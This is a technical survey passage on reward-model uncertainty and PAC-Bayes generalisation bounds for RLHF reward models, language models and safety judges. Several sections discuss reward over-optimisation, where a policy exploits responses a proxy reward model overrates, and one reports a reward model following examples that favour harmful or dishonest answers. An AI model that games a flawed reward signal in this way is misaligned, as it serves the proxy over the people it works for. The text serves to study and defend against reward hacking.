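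### What the penalty achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the method with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. This "gold" model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. It labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Yang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on those labels, then applied the Laplace approximation. For each of 1,000 prompts, the policy generated 12,500 responses. The proxy picked the best of n, and the gold model scored that response.

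With an ordinary proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy's own score kept rising. Subtracting the uncertainty reduced this decline. An ensemble of proxies did much better than a single one, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member improved the result further. The two forms of penalty performed about equally well.

This is good evidence that the variance identifies some of the responses the proxy overrates. However, it comes from one small proxy, and the judge was another reward model rather than people. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit for policies trained by reinforcement learning, but its results section reports only best-of-n sampling.

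*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a value for k, which Yang and colleagues had left adjustable. It assumes an adversary that can worsen the reward distribution, subject to a KL penalty. For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance Λ, the result is μ − Λ/(2β), where β is the weight on response KL. At β = 0.1, a variance of 0.2 lowers the reward by a full point. Without the adversary, a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem gives μ + Λ/(2β), which raises the reward of uncertain responses, so caution is an additional choice and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

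The formula's accuracy also depends on how accurately the variance is estimated. The same paper calculates that an ensemble of five models estimates the variance with a relative error of about 71%.

### Newer Bayesian reward models

Later designs put the uncertainty elsewhere. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, training penalises the KL divergence of the random features and last-layer weights from a prior. With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter network, this method raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a set of comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In a small blind test of 50 response pairs, two human experts preferred the policy trained with this reward model 51% of the time and the original policy 31%.

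In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) use a network that reads example comparisons along with the prompt. It outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that someone with the preferences in those examples would choose one response over the other. On the benchmark RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model without examples reached 70.2%, so the main benefit is flexibility. The network also followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest responses, with up to 89% accuracy.

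Hong and colleagues present a theorem as a guarantee against over-optimisation. For a single comparison, the training loss has a unique minimum, where the predicted probability is below 1. But the position of this minimum depends only on the prior and the weight of the KL penalty, so with the paper's settings the optimal prediction is 92% with one example and 99.4% with 16, whatever the comparison. The theorem describes the minimum of the training loss and does not bound errors on new comparisons.

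*RewardUQ* compared four common methods: two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Gaussian posterior over the last layer. None was best throughout. To save computation, its last-layer method omits the factor p(1 − p) from the curvature. That factor is never more than 0.25, so omitting it gives each preference comparison at least four times the weight it would have under Bayes' rule.

### Why none of these is yet a guarantee

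Each of these methods has a setting that changes the size of its uncertainty without new data. This setting is the prior variance in a Laplace approximation and the weight on the KL penalty in the newer models. The intervals in *RewardUQ* extend β standard deviations on either side of the score, where β is a scaling factor unrelated to the weight on response KL.

Researchers tune such settings by checking calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies on held-out data. *RewardUQ* screened out settings with an average gap of more than 5 percentage points. Good calibration is evidence that the uncertainty is about right for that kind of data, but calibration can change when the data change. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) evaluates an adapter method called C-LoRA on multiple-choice questions. After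 fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the method had a calibration error of 6.5% on the same kind of question, but 26% on chemistry and 30% on physics.

To get a certificate, the developer has to fix a prior over everything the comparisons influenced, compute the parameter KL, and measure the average error of models drawn from the posterior. The newer models don't meet the first requirement. The non-negative reward model trains the main body of its network on the comparisons without putting a distribution over it, and the in-context model has no distribution over its weights. The KL terms in their training losses cover only the random parts. Under a Gaussian prior over all the trained weights, the parameter KL of both models is infinite.

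Laplace-LoRA does have a distribution over every adapter weight, but its predictions usually come from the linear approximation in step 4, which works better than sampling weights and running the full network. The slopes of that approximation depend on θ̂, and therefore on the comparisons. To get a valid bound, a developer can either measure the error of the full network with sampled weights or linearise around a point chosen before seeing the comparisons.

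### The price of a million weights

Suppose an adapter has one million weights, about as many as rank-8 adapters for 18 of the matrices described above. Training leaves the posterior mean at the prior mean but reduces each weight's variance to a tenth of its prior value. By the Gaussian formula in the previous section, each weight costs

½ × (0.1 − 1 + ln 10) = 0.701 nats,

and the million together cost about 701,000 nats. With 50,000 comparisons, the added term in the square-root bound is √(701,300/100,000), or about 2.6. The bound is therefore vacuous even if the reward model makes no training errors.

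To keep the added term to 0.1, the KL divergence can be only about 990 nats. That is enough for about 1,400 weights at this precision. If it is spread evenly over all million weights, each variance can shrink by only about 6%. Keeping both the original posterior and the 0.1 limit would take about 35 million comparisons. These figures assume that the mean does not move. Moving each weight's mean by a tenth of its prior standard deviation adds 5,000 nats in total.

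An exact version of the Laplace calculation would give a less extreme result. Each comparison adds curvature in only one direction, so 50,000 comparisons can narrow the posterior in at most 50,000 of the million directions. If the variance in each of those directions falls to a tenth of its prior value, the KL divergence is about 35,000 nats and the added term is 0.59. A model with 25% training error would then have a bound of 84%, which is still above the 50% error rate of random guessing.

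### Tempering

One response is tempering, which counts each comparison as less than a full observation. PAC-Bayes theory supports this. With the log loss capped at a range of 5, a parameter KL of 500 nats and 50,000 comparisons, a λ of about 2,800 minimises Catoni's bound. The posterior that minimises the bound at this λ counts each comparison as about one eighteenth of an observation.

Tempering also has a Bayesian motivation when none of the models is correct. According to Germain and colleagues, Grünwald's *Safe Bayesian* algorithm uses the data to choose how much to temper in that case. For a valid certificate, the analyst has to pick λ from a list fixed in advance, which loosens the bound by the same small amount as trying several priors.

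Tempering is not enough for the million-weight adapter. Counting each comparison as one eighteenth of an observation leaves each variance at two thirds of its prior value. The parameter KL falls to about 36,000 nats and the added term to 0.60. Reaching 990 nats would require counting each comparison as about 1/137 of an observation, so all 50,000 would count as about 365. The posterior would then stay very close to the prior, having learned very little from the data.

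The Bayesian reward models described above are often tuned in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues prefer a setting that counts the observed choice ten times when there is one example comparison and 160 times when there are 16. This may improve accuracy, but it makes the posterior more confident than Bayes' rule would.

### Posteriors over fewer weights

Reducing the number of random weights has a larger effect. For the 512-weight final layer in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, reducing each variance to a tenth of its prior value without shifting the mean gives a KL divergence of 359 nats. The bound then adds 0.061 to the training error, so a training error of 25% gives a non-vacuous bound of 31.1%.

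This calculation is valid only if the rest of the network was not trained on the same comparisons, and that restriction can reduce accuracy. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen network did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model. Those networks had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, which would have to exclude the comparisons used to compute the bound.

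Samplawski and colleagues reduce the number of random parameters without freezing the adapter. They insert a short vector s between the two adapter matrices, making the change to each weight matrix B·diag(s)·A, and put a distribution only over s. At rank 8, each adapted matrix has eight random numbers. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 500 in total, each with a mean and a variance, which adds about 1,000 parameters. If each number's posterior variance were a tenth of its prior variance, this reduction in variance would add about 350 nats to the KL divergence.

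But training also adjusts A and B on the same data, and the 350 nats don't account for that fitting. Putting this figure into the theorem would give an invalid certificate. The developer could instead split the data, as described earlier, and train A and B on the first part only. Or they could fix A and B at random beforehand and train only s, though the model may then fit the comparisons less well.

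## How non-vacuous bounds for language models are obtained

Non-vacuous bounds now exist for language models with 70 billion weights, even though Gaussian posteriors over many weights loosen the bounds. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound for digit recognition was the first for a deep network with many more parameters than training examples. The work on language models replaces their Gaussian prior with a discrete one based on description length. The researcher then has to find a network that predicts well and has a short description.

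### From a network to a number of bits

The usual prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, gives a model a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute K, but the size of any compressed file that decompresses to the model gives an upper limit on it, which is all a valid bound needs. The file must also mark its own end, which adds a few dozen bits.

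The file can leave out anything the researcher fixed before seeing the data. The decoder includes the architecture and the decompression software, and it can regenerate the random starting weights exactly from a short seed number. The file only needs to contain the result of training.

Researchers shrink that result by training only a small set of parameters and then quantising them, or rounding each one to a value from a short list. Arithmetic coding then gives common values shorter codes. A value that makes up half of the parameters takes about 1 bit each time, and one that makes up a sixteenth takes about 4. Training fewer parameters and rounding them more coarsely both raise the training loss, so the best bound requires a balance between training loss and compressed size.

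### SubLoRA

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web documents. The smallest network had 124 million weights. They treated each document as one data point because the words within a document depend on each other.

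With eight million data points, the model's description must be very short. The square-root term alone reaches 100% when the description is about 23 million bits long, or 0.19 bits per weight. Ordinary rounding can't compress the model enough, because it needs at least 1 bit per weight.

The SubLoRA method combines low-rank adaptation with a second restriction. It freezes the network's random starting weights and adds low-rank adapters to some of the attention matrices and to the output layer. It computes all the adapter weights from a much shorter vector, using a fixed random matrix. Training changes only this vector, which had between 5,000 and 200,000 entries, so everything the network learns about language has to fit into it.

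Near the end of training, the researchers rounded the vector's entries to 11 or 17 shared values, while continuing to adjust both the vector and the values. With 11 values, 50,000 entries take at most 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. For 8 million documents, a description of that length adds 8.7 percentage points to a bound on an error rate. The researchers also searched a grid of 576 combinations of vector length, learning rate and other settings, and recording which one they chose takes only about 10 bits.

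### Prediction smoothing and subsampling

For a language model, the log loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) As with reward models, this loss has no upper limit, and the bound requires one. Instead of capping it, Lotfi and colleagues changed the model's predictions, mixing them with a uniform guess over the vocabulary:

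smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is between 0 and 1. No token's probability can now fall below α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. With α = 0.1, the maximum loss is 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but allows larger losses, which widens the margin. The researchers could choose α after training, because recording the choice takes only a few bits.

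The loss now has a range of about 18.8 bits, and the margin scales with that range, so the 8.7 percentage points in the example above become 1.6 bits per token.

The researchers estimated the average training loss from a random sample of 10,000 documents, which took 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Computing it on all the training documents would have taken three days on eight. The sample's average can differ from the full average by chance, so the bound needs a second margin, which is about 0.2 bits at a 5% failure probability and α = 0.1.

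### What the first bounds certified

The table gives the bounds for the 124-million-weight network, with the actual loss on held-out documents in the last row.

| | SubLoRA | LoRA only | Short vector only | Ordinary training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on loss (bits per token) | 12.12 | 13.09 | 14.59 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Bound on error, best guess | 96.4% | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.99% |
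| Bound on error, top 100 guesses | 58.3% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Held-out loss (bits per token) | 10.53 | 11.21 | 13.85 | 4.35 | – |

SubLoRA's bounds are non-vacuous, but they apply to a compressed language model that performs badly. Its held-out loss is more than twice that of the ordinary network, and it often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary network, which people would want to use, writes reasonable sentences, but its own bound is vacuous and the compressed model's guarantee does not apply to it.

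*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the original model's risk is at most the bound for a simpler surrogate plus some margins and the measured difference between the two models' losses. The margin for the measured difference has no description-length term, so it is justified only when the difference is measured on data that influenced neither model, and a developer with such data could test the original model on it directly.

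The bounds did not get worse as the networks grew. The bound on the loss was 11.96 bits for the network with 354 million weights and 12.01 bits for the one with 849 million, both slightly below the bound for the smallest network. Non-vacuous bounds also required the networks to learn real structure in the text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on the best-guess error became vacuous.

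### Counting tokens instead of documents

OpenWebText has about a thousand times as many tokens as documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as a data point, even though tokens depend on the text before them. It compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Each difference has mean zero given that text, so Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for such sequences, limits how far their sum can stray from zero. The resulting bound has the same form as before, but n is now the number of tokens.

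With 9 billion data points, the description can be much longer, so the researchers dropped the short vector and tried other ways to build large matrices from fewer numbers. Monarch matrices worked best. Each is a product of two matrices made of small blocks, with the entries rearranged in between. For a 124-million-weight network, the bound on the loss fell from 10.49 bits with SubLoRA to 7.65 with Monarch matrices.

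They then took the published GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained in the ordinary way, and changed it only by quantising it. The quantised model writes fluent text, and its bound was 7.61 bits. This largely answers the objection that only a severely degraded model can have a non-vacuous bound. The guarantee covers only the quantised version, but people do run quantised models.

For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for a table of how often each token follows another, and got 10.5 bits. SubLoRA's bound is no better than this. Tables that use longer contexts need so much storage that their bounds get worse, reaching 22.4 bits with four tokens of context. GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits is lower than the bound for any of these tables.

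The largest models in the study were from Meta's LLaMA family, which other researchers had already quantised. The data were 1.2 trillion tokens from Amber, an open training dataset. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what LLaMA was trained on, but the bound doesn't require the model to have been trained on the data used to evaluate it. These are the bounds on the loss in bits per token, where random guessing gives 14.97:

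| Model | 2 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | Chat version, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.49 | 4.54 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.96 | 4.77 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 7.33 | 6.40 |

(The paper's main text gives 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B, apparently from the chat version's row in the full results.)

LLaMA2-70B predicts the training text better than the smaller models but has the worst bound, because it has ten times as many weights as LLaMA2-7B and its bound is computed from the same number of data points. At 2 bits per weight, the square root in the bound is about 0.20 for LLaMA2-70B and 0.06 for LLaMA2-7B, before multiplying by the range of the loss. A developer who chose between them by their bounds would therefore pick the weaker model.

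The bounds measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, not how helpful, honest or safe it is. This is why the chat versions' bounds got worse when Meta fine-tuned them to be better assistants. A model could also predict harmful text very accurately and have an excellent bound.

### The contexts in the token-level bound

The token-level theorem also guarantees less than the document-level one. It bounds

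the average, over positions i in the training text, of the expected loss on a new token i, given the actual tokens before it.

Suppose a training document contains the words "The committee met on Tuesday and decided to postpone". If the last word were drawn again from the same source, given the same preceding words, it might be "approve" or "reject". The bound covers the model's loss on such redrawn words, averaged over all positions in the training data. It doesn't cover the loss on a new document about another committee, because the contexts in that document may not appear in the training data.

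The difference matters most where the context almost determines the next token. Resampling then returns the same token nearly every time, so the expected loss is close to the training loss and gives little information about generalisation. Where many continuations are plausible, as at the start of a sentence, a model can't get a low expected loss just by remembering the one it saw. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how varied the continuations are, and found considerable variety even late in a passage.

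They also argue that the bounded quantity predicts other measures of performance. Across four GPT-2 models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, an estimate of it had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other language tasks and 99.1% with perplexity, another measure of prediction quality. But larger models do better on almost every measure, so a high correlation among only four models is weak evidence that the token-level bound controls performance on new documents.

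In some applications, the known contexts are the ones that matter. For example, biologists often design antibodies by starting from existing sequences and changing individual amino acids. For an antibody sequence model with 94 million weights, the bound on the loss was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

### Bounds for compute-optimal models

LLaMA2-7B benefits from about 170 tokens of Amber text per weight. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation use about 20 tokens per weight, the compute-optimal or Chinchilla ratio. Because this ratio stays fixed as models grow, adding data doesn't reduce the description length per token unless the model also becomes more compressible.

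*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound for this case. Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible loss, while the paper's new inequality also uses how much the losses vary around their expected values under the model's own predictions. Let C be the description length per token in nats, including a negligible allowance for the confidence level. The largest term in the margin is now C times ln V, where the earlier bound had the square root of C.

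They give a typical example with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, which makes C about 1/9 by their rounding. The margin has four parts:

- 1.2 nats for the description length
- 0.5 nats for prediction smoothing
- 0.1 nats for the loss of accuracy from quantisation
- 0.03 nats for the variation in the loss

The margin totals about 1.8 nats per token. Adding it to a training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8 nats, well below the 11 nats of random guessing. But the margin is almost as large as the training loss, so the bound can't distinguish a model that generalises almost perfectly from one that does considerably worse.

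Finzi and colleagues measured their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and intermediate versions. They chose versions close to the compute-optimal ratio and quantised them to 4 bits per weight. They excluded the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it failed to quantise properly. The bound improved with size across the remaining models. The terms for description length and smoothing stayed constant, so the improvement came from lower training loss, less variation in the loss and smaller quantisation errors.

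Assuming a constant number of bits per weight probably overstates how much larger models have learned. The researchers estimated the information in each model from its loss during training and found it grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If that is right, the description length per token shrinks as models grow. But the estimate did not come with a code that could reconstruct the model, so it could not support a rigorous bound.

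### Coding the training instead of the weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplies what that estimate lacked. It encodes a "student" model by describing how the model learned instead of listing its weights. The student starts from random weights that the decoder can regenerate. At each step, it generates a list of possible training batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the decoder can reproduce. The encoder uses a "teacher" model, which trains on real text, to select one batch so that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution. The code records only the batch's position in the list, and the student trains on that batch.

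The decoder can repeat all of this without the teacher. Each step adds roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over batches to the description length, so it adds very little when the two distributions are close. The total description length replaces the parameter KL in the bound, even though each step's divergence is between distributions over text.

The number of attempts needed to find the right batch grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues sampled the batches directly from the teacher and calculated how long the code would be. They didn't have to produce the code itself, because a bound only requires that a short code exists. They estimated that chance would change the code's length by less than 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

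Compute-optimal models needed around 1 bit per weight, and larger ones needed less. For models of up to about a billion weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, the new bounds were tighter than bounds that assumed 4-bit quantisation with no loss of accuracy. On OpenWebText, read one character at a time, the margin for a compute-optimal model with 247 million weights was 0.26 nats per character. An English token has about four characters, so this is roughly 1 nat per token, an improvement on 1.8, though the models and data differ.

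This certificate again covers a substitute, the student, and not the teacher that trained on the real text. The code also requires a special training run that takes about 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary one, and it can't be applied to a finished model when only its final weights are available.

Even a tight bound does not explain why training finds compressible models. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows low complexity without explaining it, and that they bound the loss on natural text, although the quality of generated text may matter more. Under the newer code, the description length does at least grow with memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the description length grew fast enough that the bound was best after about one pass.

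### Shorter descriptions for fine-tuned models

Pretraining has an advantage over preference learning because it uses far more data. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-7B takes 14 billion bits, which is only 0.012 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, a reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons would have to fit in about 580 bits.

Fine-tuning makes such short descriptions possible because the pretrained model can be part of the decoder, provided its training did not use the data in the bound. The file then only has to describe how fine-tuning changed the model. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with SubLoRA on two yes-or-no tasks. The bound on the error rate was 35.3% for recognising duplicate questions and 38.9% for judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Both bounds were above 50% when training started from random weights. However, always giving the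 more common answer would be wrong about 37% of the time on the first task and 30% on the second, so the second bound doesn't rule out a model that ignores the sentence.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes only the change from a pretrained model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers models adapted by optimising the prompt. A uniform prior over prompts can give a vacuous bound even when the prompt is short. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt takes 216 nats to encode under this prior, which adds 46 percentage points to the error bound for 500 examples. The paper therefore uses more informative priors.

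The smallest descriptions so far are for safety judges, models that classify whether a response is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Their most compact adapter, LoRA-GT, can have as few as one trainable number per layer, which fixed matrices expand into changes to all the layer's weights. At 2 bits per number, the trainable numbers for a 32-layer judge take 64 bits. Quantisation also needs a scale to turn the rounded values back into weights. A 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole network, which brings the total to 80 bits.

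On BeaverTails, a dataset with 300,567 labelled examples, LoRA-GT gave bounds on the error rate between 16.9% and 22.6%. Ordinary LoRA adapters took 0.8 to 28 million bits, and their bounds were all 100%. The compact LoRA-GT adapters had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA's.

With that much data, the error bound for an adapter described in 80 bits is only about one percentage point above its training error. But 80 bits is the length of ten typed characters, so an adapter that small can only adjust abilities the judge already has.

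## PAC-Bayes bounds for reward models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published non-vacuous PAC-Bayes certificate for a reward model trained on human preferences. The closest results are the certificates for safety judges by Lamb, Torr and Rudner. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring* introduces the same LoRA-GT adapters and also certifies how uncertain a safety monitor's predictions are. But a judge classifies one response at a time, while a reward model has to predict which of two responses a person will prefer, and people often disagree.

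Several papers prove bounds for reward models. Most state the formula without computing its value, though some give enough detail to estimate it.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, for example to a mathematics problem. Developers often use one to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to these models. Each data point is a question, a partial solution and a label of 1 if the partial solution is helpful and 0 if not. The loss is the absolute difference between the score and the label. Their version of the theorem is the square-root bound with ln(n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ) and n − 1 in place of n, which makes it slightly looser. It assumes that the data points are i.i.d., which is doubtful here because training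 sets for process reward models contain many partial solutions to the same question, and each one includes the steps before it. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, has about 800,000 labelled steps but far fewer independent data points.

Developers normally use a single trained network, so the paper also gives a version for a posterior that puts all its probability on one parameter setting, φ. The parameter KL then becomes ln(1/P(φ)), which is finite only if the prior is discrete. Song and colleagues assume that this KL is at most c·k·ln d, where k is the number of non-zero weights, d is the total number of weights and c is a constant. They do not construct a discrete prior or a code for their networks.

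They do not report a value for the bound. With c = 1, 7 billion weights and 800,000 data points, the bound adds about 316 to the training error, so it is vacuous by a wide margin.

The experiments use sparsity, the proportion of weights close to zero, as a stand-in for the bound. Across five reward models, the sparsest had the lowest test loss and the least sparse had the highest. This is weak evidence for a general relationship because there are only five models, and they differ in size and training data. Sparsity also barely affects the bound. Among the 7-billion-weight models, one had 0.6% of its weights near zero and the sparsest had 2.9%, a difference that lowers the added term only from 316 to 313.

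Song and colleagues also trained a small controller that decides how many candidate solutions to sample and keep at each step. It beat the standard search methods on two sets of math problems. Giving the controller the sparsity figure raised accuracy on one of them, MATH-500, by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. But each reward model has only one sparsity figure, so the controller may have used it only to tell the models apart.

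### From step scores to correct answers

The same paper tries to turn a bound on reward error into a bound on the accuracy of the selected answer. It considers N candidate solutions to one question and proves that the selected answer is correct with probability at least

p × [1 − δ − (N − 1)·exp(−γ²/8ε²)].

Here p is the probability that at least one candidate has a high enough true reward to be correct, and γ is the gap in true reward between the best candidate and the next best. The theorem requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's score is off by more than ε. It also assumes that the errors are independent and have mean zero.

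The paper uses its PAC-Bayes bound as ε, but that bound limits only how much the average loss rises on fresh data. Even a limit on the average error would not limit the error on each candidate. If the average error is 0.01, one candidate in ten could have an error of 0.1, and 16 independent candidates would then include at least one such error 81% of the time. The search also picks the candidate with the highest score, so it tends to select candidates that the reward model overrates.

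Even with a valid ε, the formula is of little use. If γ is more than 2ε, the best candidate always gets the highest score, because errors of at most ε can't close the gap. If γ is 2ε or less, the exponential is at least 0.61, so with three or more candidates the expression in brackets is negative and the bound is vacuous. The bound is also vacuous when two candidates are equally good, even if both are correct, because γ is then zero.

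Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, study process reward models whose labels come from formal verification tools, which check logic and proofs automatically. They describe their bounds as tight to within a small constant factor. However, their formula for the required number of training examples divides by the square of a product that includes the labels' error rate and the distance between the training and test tasks. The required number therefore goes to infinity as the labels become perfect or the tasks become identical, but it should decrease in both cases.

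### The variational reward model

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies PAC-Bayes to a reward model for ordinary preference comparisons. One part of the network takes the prompt and outputs a distribution over the importance of goals such as honesty and helpfulness. Another takes the prompt and a response and outputs a Gaussian distribution over features such as coherence. A decoder turns a sample from each distribution into a score. Training penalises the KL divergence of these distributions from fixed priors.

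The theorem bounds the error rate on new comparisons by the training error plus

√[ (D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) ],

where N is the number of training comparisons. D adds up the KL divergences for all N of them, with one term per comparison for the goals and one for the features of each response. If a comparison contributes k nats on average, D equals kN, and the added term tends to √(k/2) as N grows. For k = 1 this is 0.71, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

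The bound cannot fall below 50%. Under the prior, the features of the preferred and rejected responses have the same distribution, so the model chooses wrongly at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of k nats can change that error rate by at most √(k/2). A training error of 10% therefore requires an average k for which √(k/2) is at least 0.4. The theorem then adds at least 40 percentage points to the training error, which brings the bound to at least 50%. The same reasoning applies to any other training error.

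The proof in the paper's appendix derives the KL term for a single comparison and introduces the sum over all N comparisons only in the last line. Omitting the sum would make the bound much tighter, but false. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the network memorises them by shifting one feature up for each preferred response and down for each rejected one. A KL divergence of 8 nats per comparison is enough to bring the training error below 0.01%. With 64,000 comparisons, the formula without the sum would give a bound of about 2%, although the error rate on new coin flips is 50%.

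The memorised labels are in the network's trained weights, which do not appear in any KL term. A valid bound would have to include the weights in a KL term, and for a single setting of the weights, that again requires a discrete prior. Liu and colleagues argue that their bound is tighter than the one for an ordinary reward model, but they compute neither bound.

VRM's benchmark results are better than its theory. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter network on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. On a cleaned version of that dataset, VRM was 92.4% accurate, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. On the safety category of RewardBench, a separate benchmark, VRM was 85.4% accurate and the ordinary model 76.7%.

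They also trained policies with both reward models and had GPT-4o judge the responses. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, an 8-billion-weight policy had a win rate of 84.0% with VRM and 60.4% with the ordinary reward model. On another benchmark, which corrects for response length, the same policy did slightly worse with VRM (52.0%) than with the ordinary model (55.3%). These results on particular test sets neither depend on the theorem nor support it.

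### Bounds by other methods

Some researchers have bounded reward-model error without PAC-Bayes. *LEASE* (2024) uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Its method generates extra comparisons and labels them with a model, so the bound includes a term for labelling errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the largest difference between training loss and expected loss over all settings of the weights. Both kinds of bound must hold for the worst network that training could have produced, so they are vacuous for a network large enough to memorise random labels unless something else restricts the weights.

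*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. If the method worked for large networks, it would limit the errors in the scores themselves, which a PAC-Bayes bound does not do. Unlike PAC-Bayes, it assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true reward and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

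The bound depends on how much information the comparisons provide about each direction in weight space. For each comparison, the researchers take the gradient of the score difference with respect to the weights and multiply it by its own transpose. They then average these matrices over the dataset. The smallest eigenvalue of the average, α, measures how much information the data provide about the direction they cover least. An earlier version of the bound needs the true weights to calculate α, whereas the version they call computable uses the learned weights.

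The bound is vacuous when α is zero. Each comparison gives information about only one direction in weight space, so α is always zero when the network has more weights than there are comparisons. It is also zero if the network's last layer adds the same constant to every score, because comparisons depend only on differences between scores. The paper's test network omits that constant.

Even a small linear model can have a vacuous bound. For a reward model with 512 trained weights on top of a frozen network, 50,000 comparisons, and score differences between −5 and 5, the paper's formula for linear models limits the typical error in a score difference to about 17 at 95% confidence. The error can't exceed 10 anyway, because the true and predicted differences both lie between −5 and 5.

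The researchers tested whether the theory could guide data collection. They used a simulated running robot, a reward model with 84 weights, and preferences generated from the simulator's own reward. After training on 100 comparisons, the model agreed with 73.4% of all preferences. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96.4%. The paper reports no value of the bound for this experiment, so the result shows only that α is useful for choosing data, at least in a small model.

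### What a certificate would take

The methods used for safety judges could also give a certificate for a preference reward model. Using a loss that counts disagreements with the human choices, with ties as errors, would avoid having to cap the log loss.

The developer would start from a network pretrained without the comparisons and fix the compression method in advance. They would then train a small adapter, compress it, and measure the compressed model's training error. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that they can use any training method, as long as the final description is short. ddkang's blog post *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives a simple rule for that related setting, which is that the trained model must fit into far fewer bits than there are training prompts.

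Comparisons that share a prompt are not independent. Suppose the 50,000 comparisons in the running example come from 10,000 independently drawn prompts, with five comparisons each. The developer can average the five losses for each prompt into one loss between 0 and 1 and use n = 10,000. The table shows the resulting 95% confidence bounds for a compressed model with 25% training error.

| Description length | 50,000 independent comparisons | 10,000 independent prompts |
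|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 27.5% | 30.6% |
| 1,000 bits | 33.4% | 43.7% |
| 5,000 bits | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| 800,000 bits | over 100% | over 100% |

The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter that Lamb and colleagues tested took about 800,000 bits. With 10,000 prompts, the bound reaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing, at about 1,800 bits, so the 66.7% bound for 5,000 bits is vacuous. The table also assumes that compression does not affect the training error. In practice, an 80-bit adapter would probably fit the comparisons less well than a 5,000-bit one, so choosing an adapter size means trading off description length against training error.

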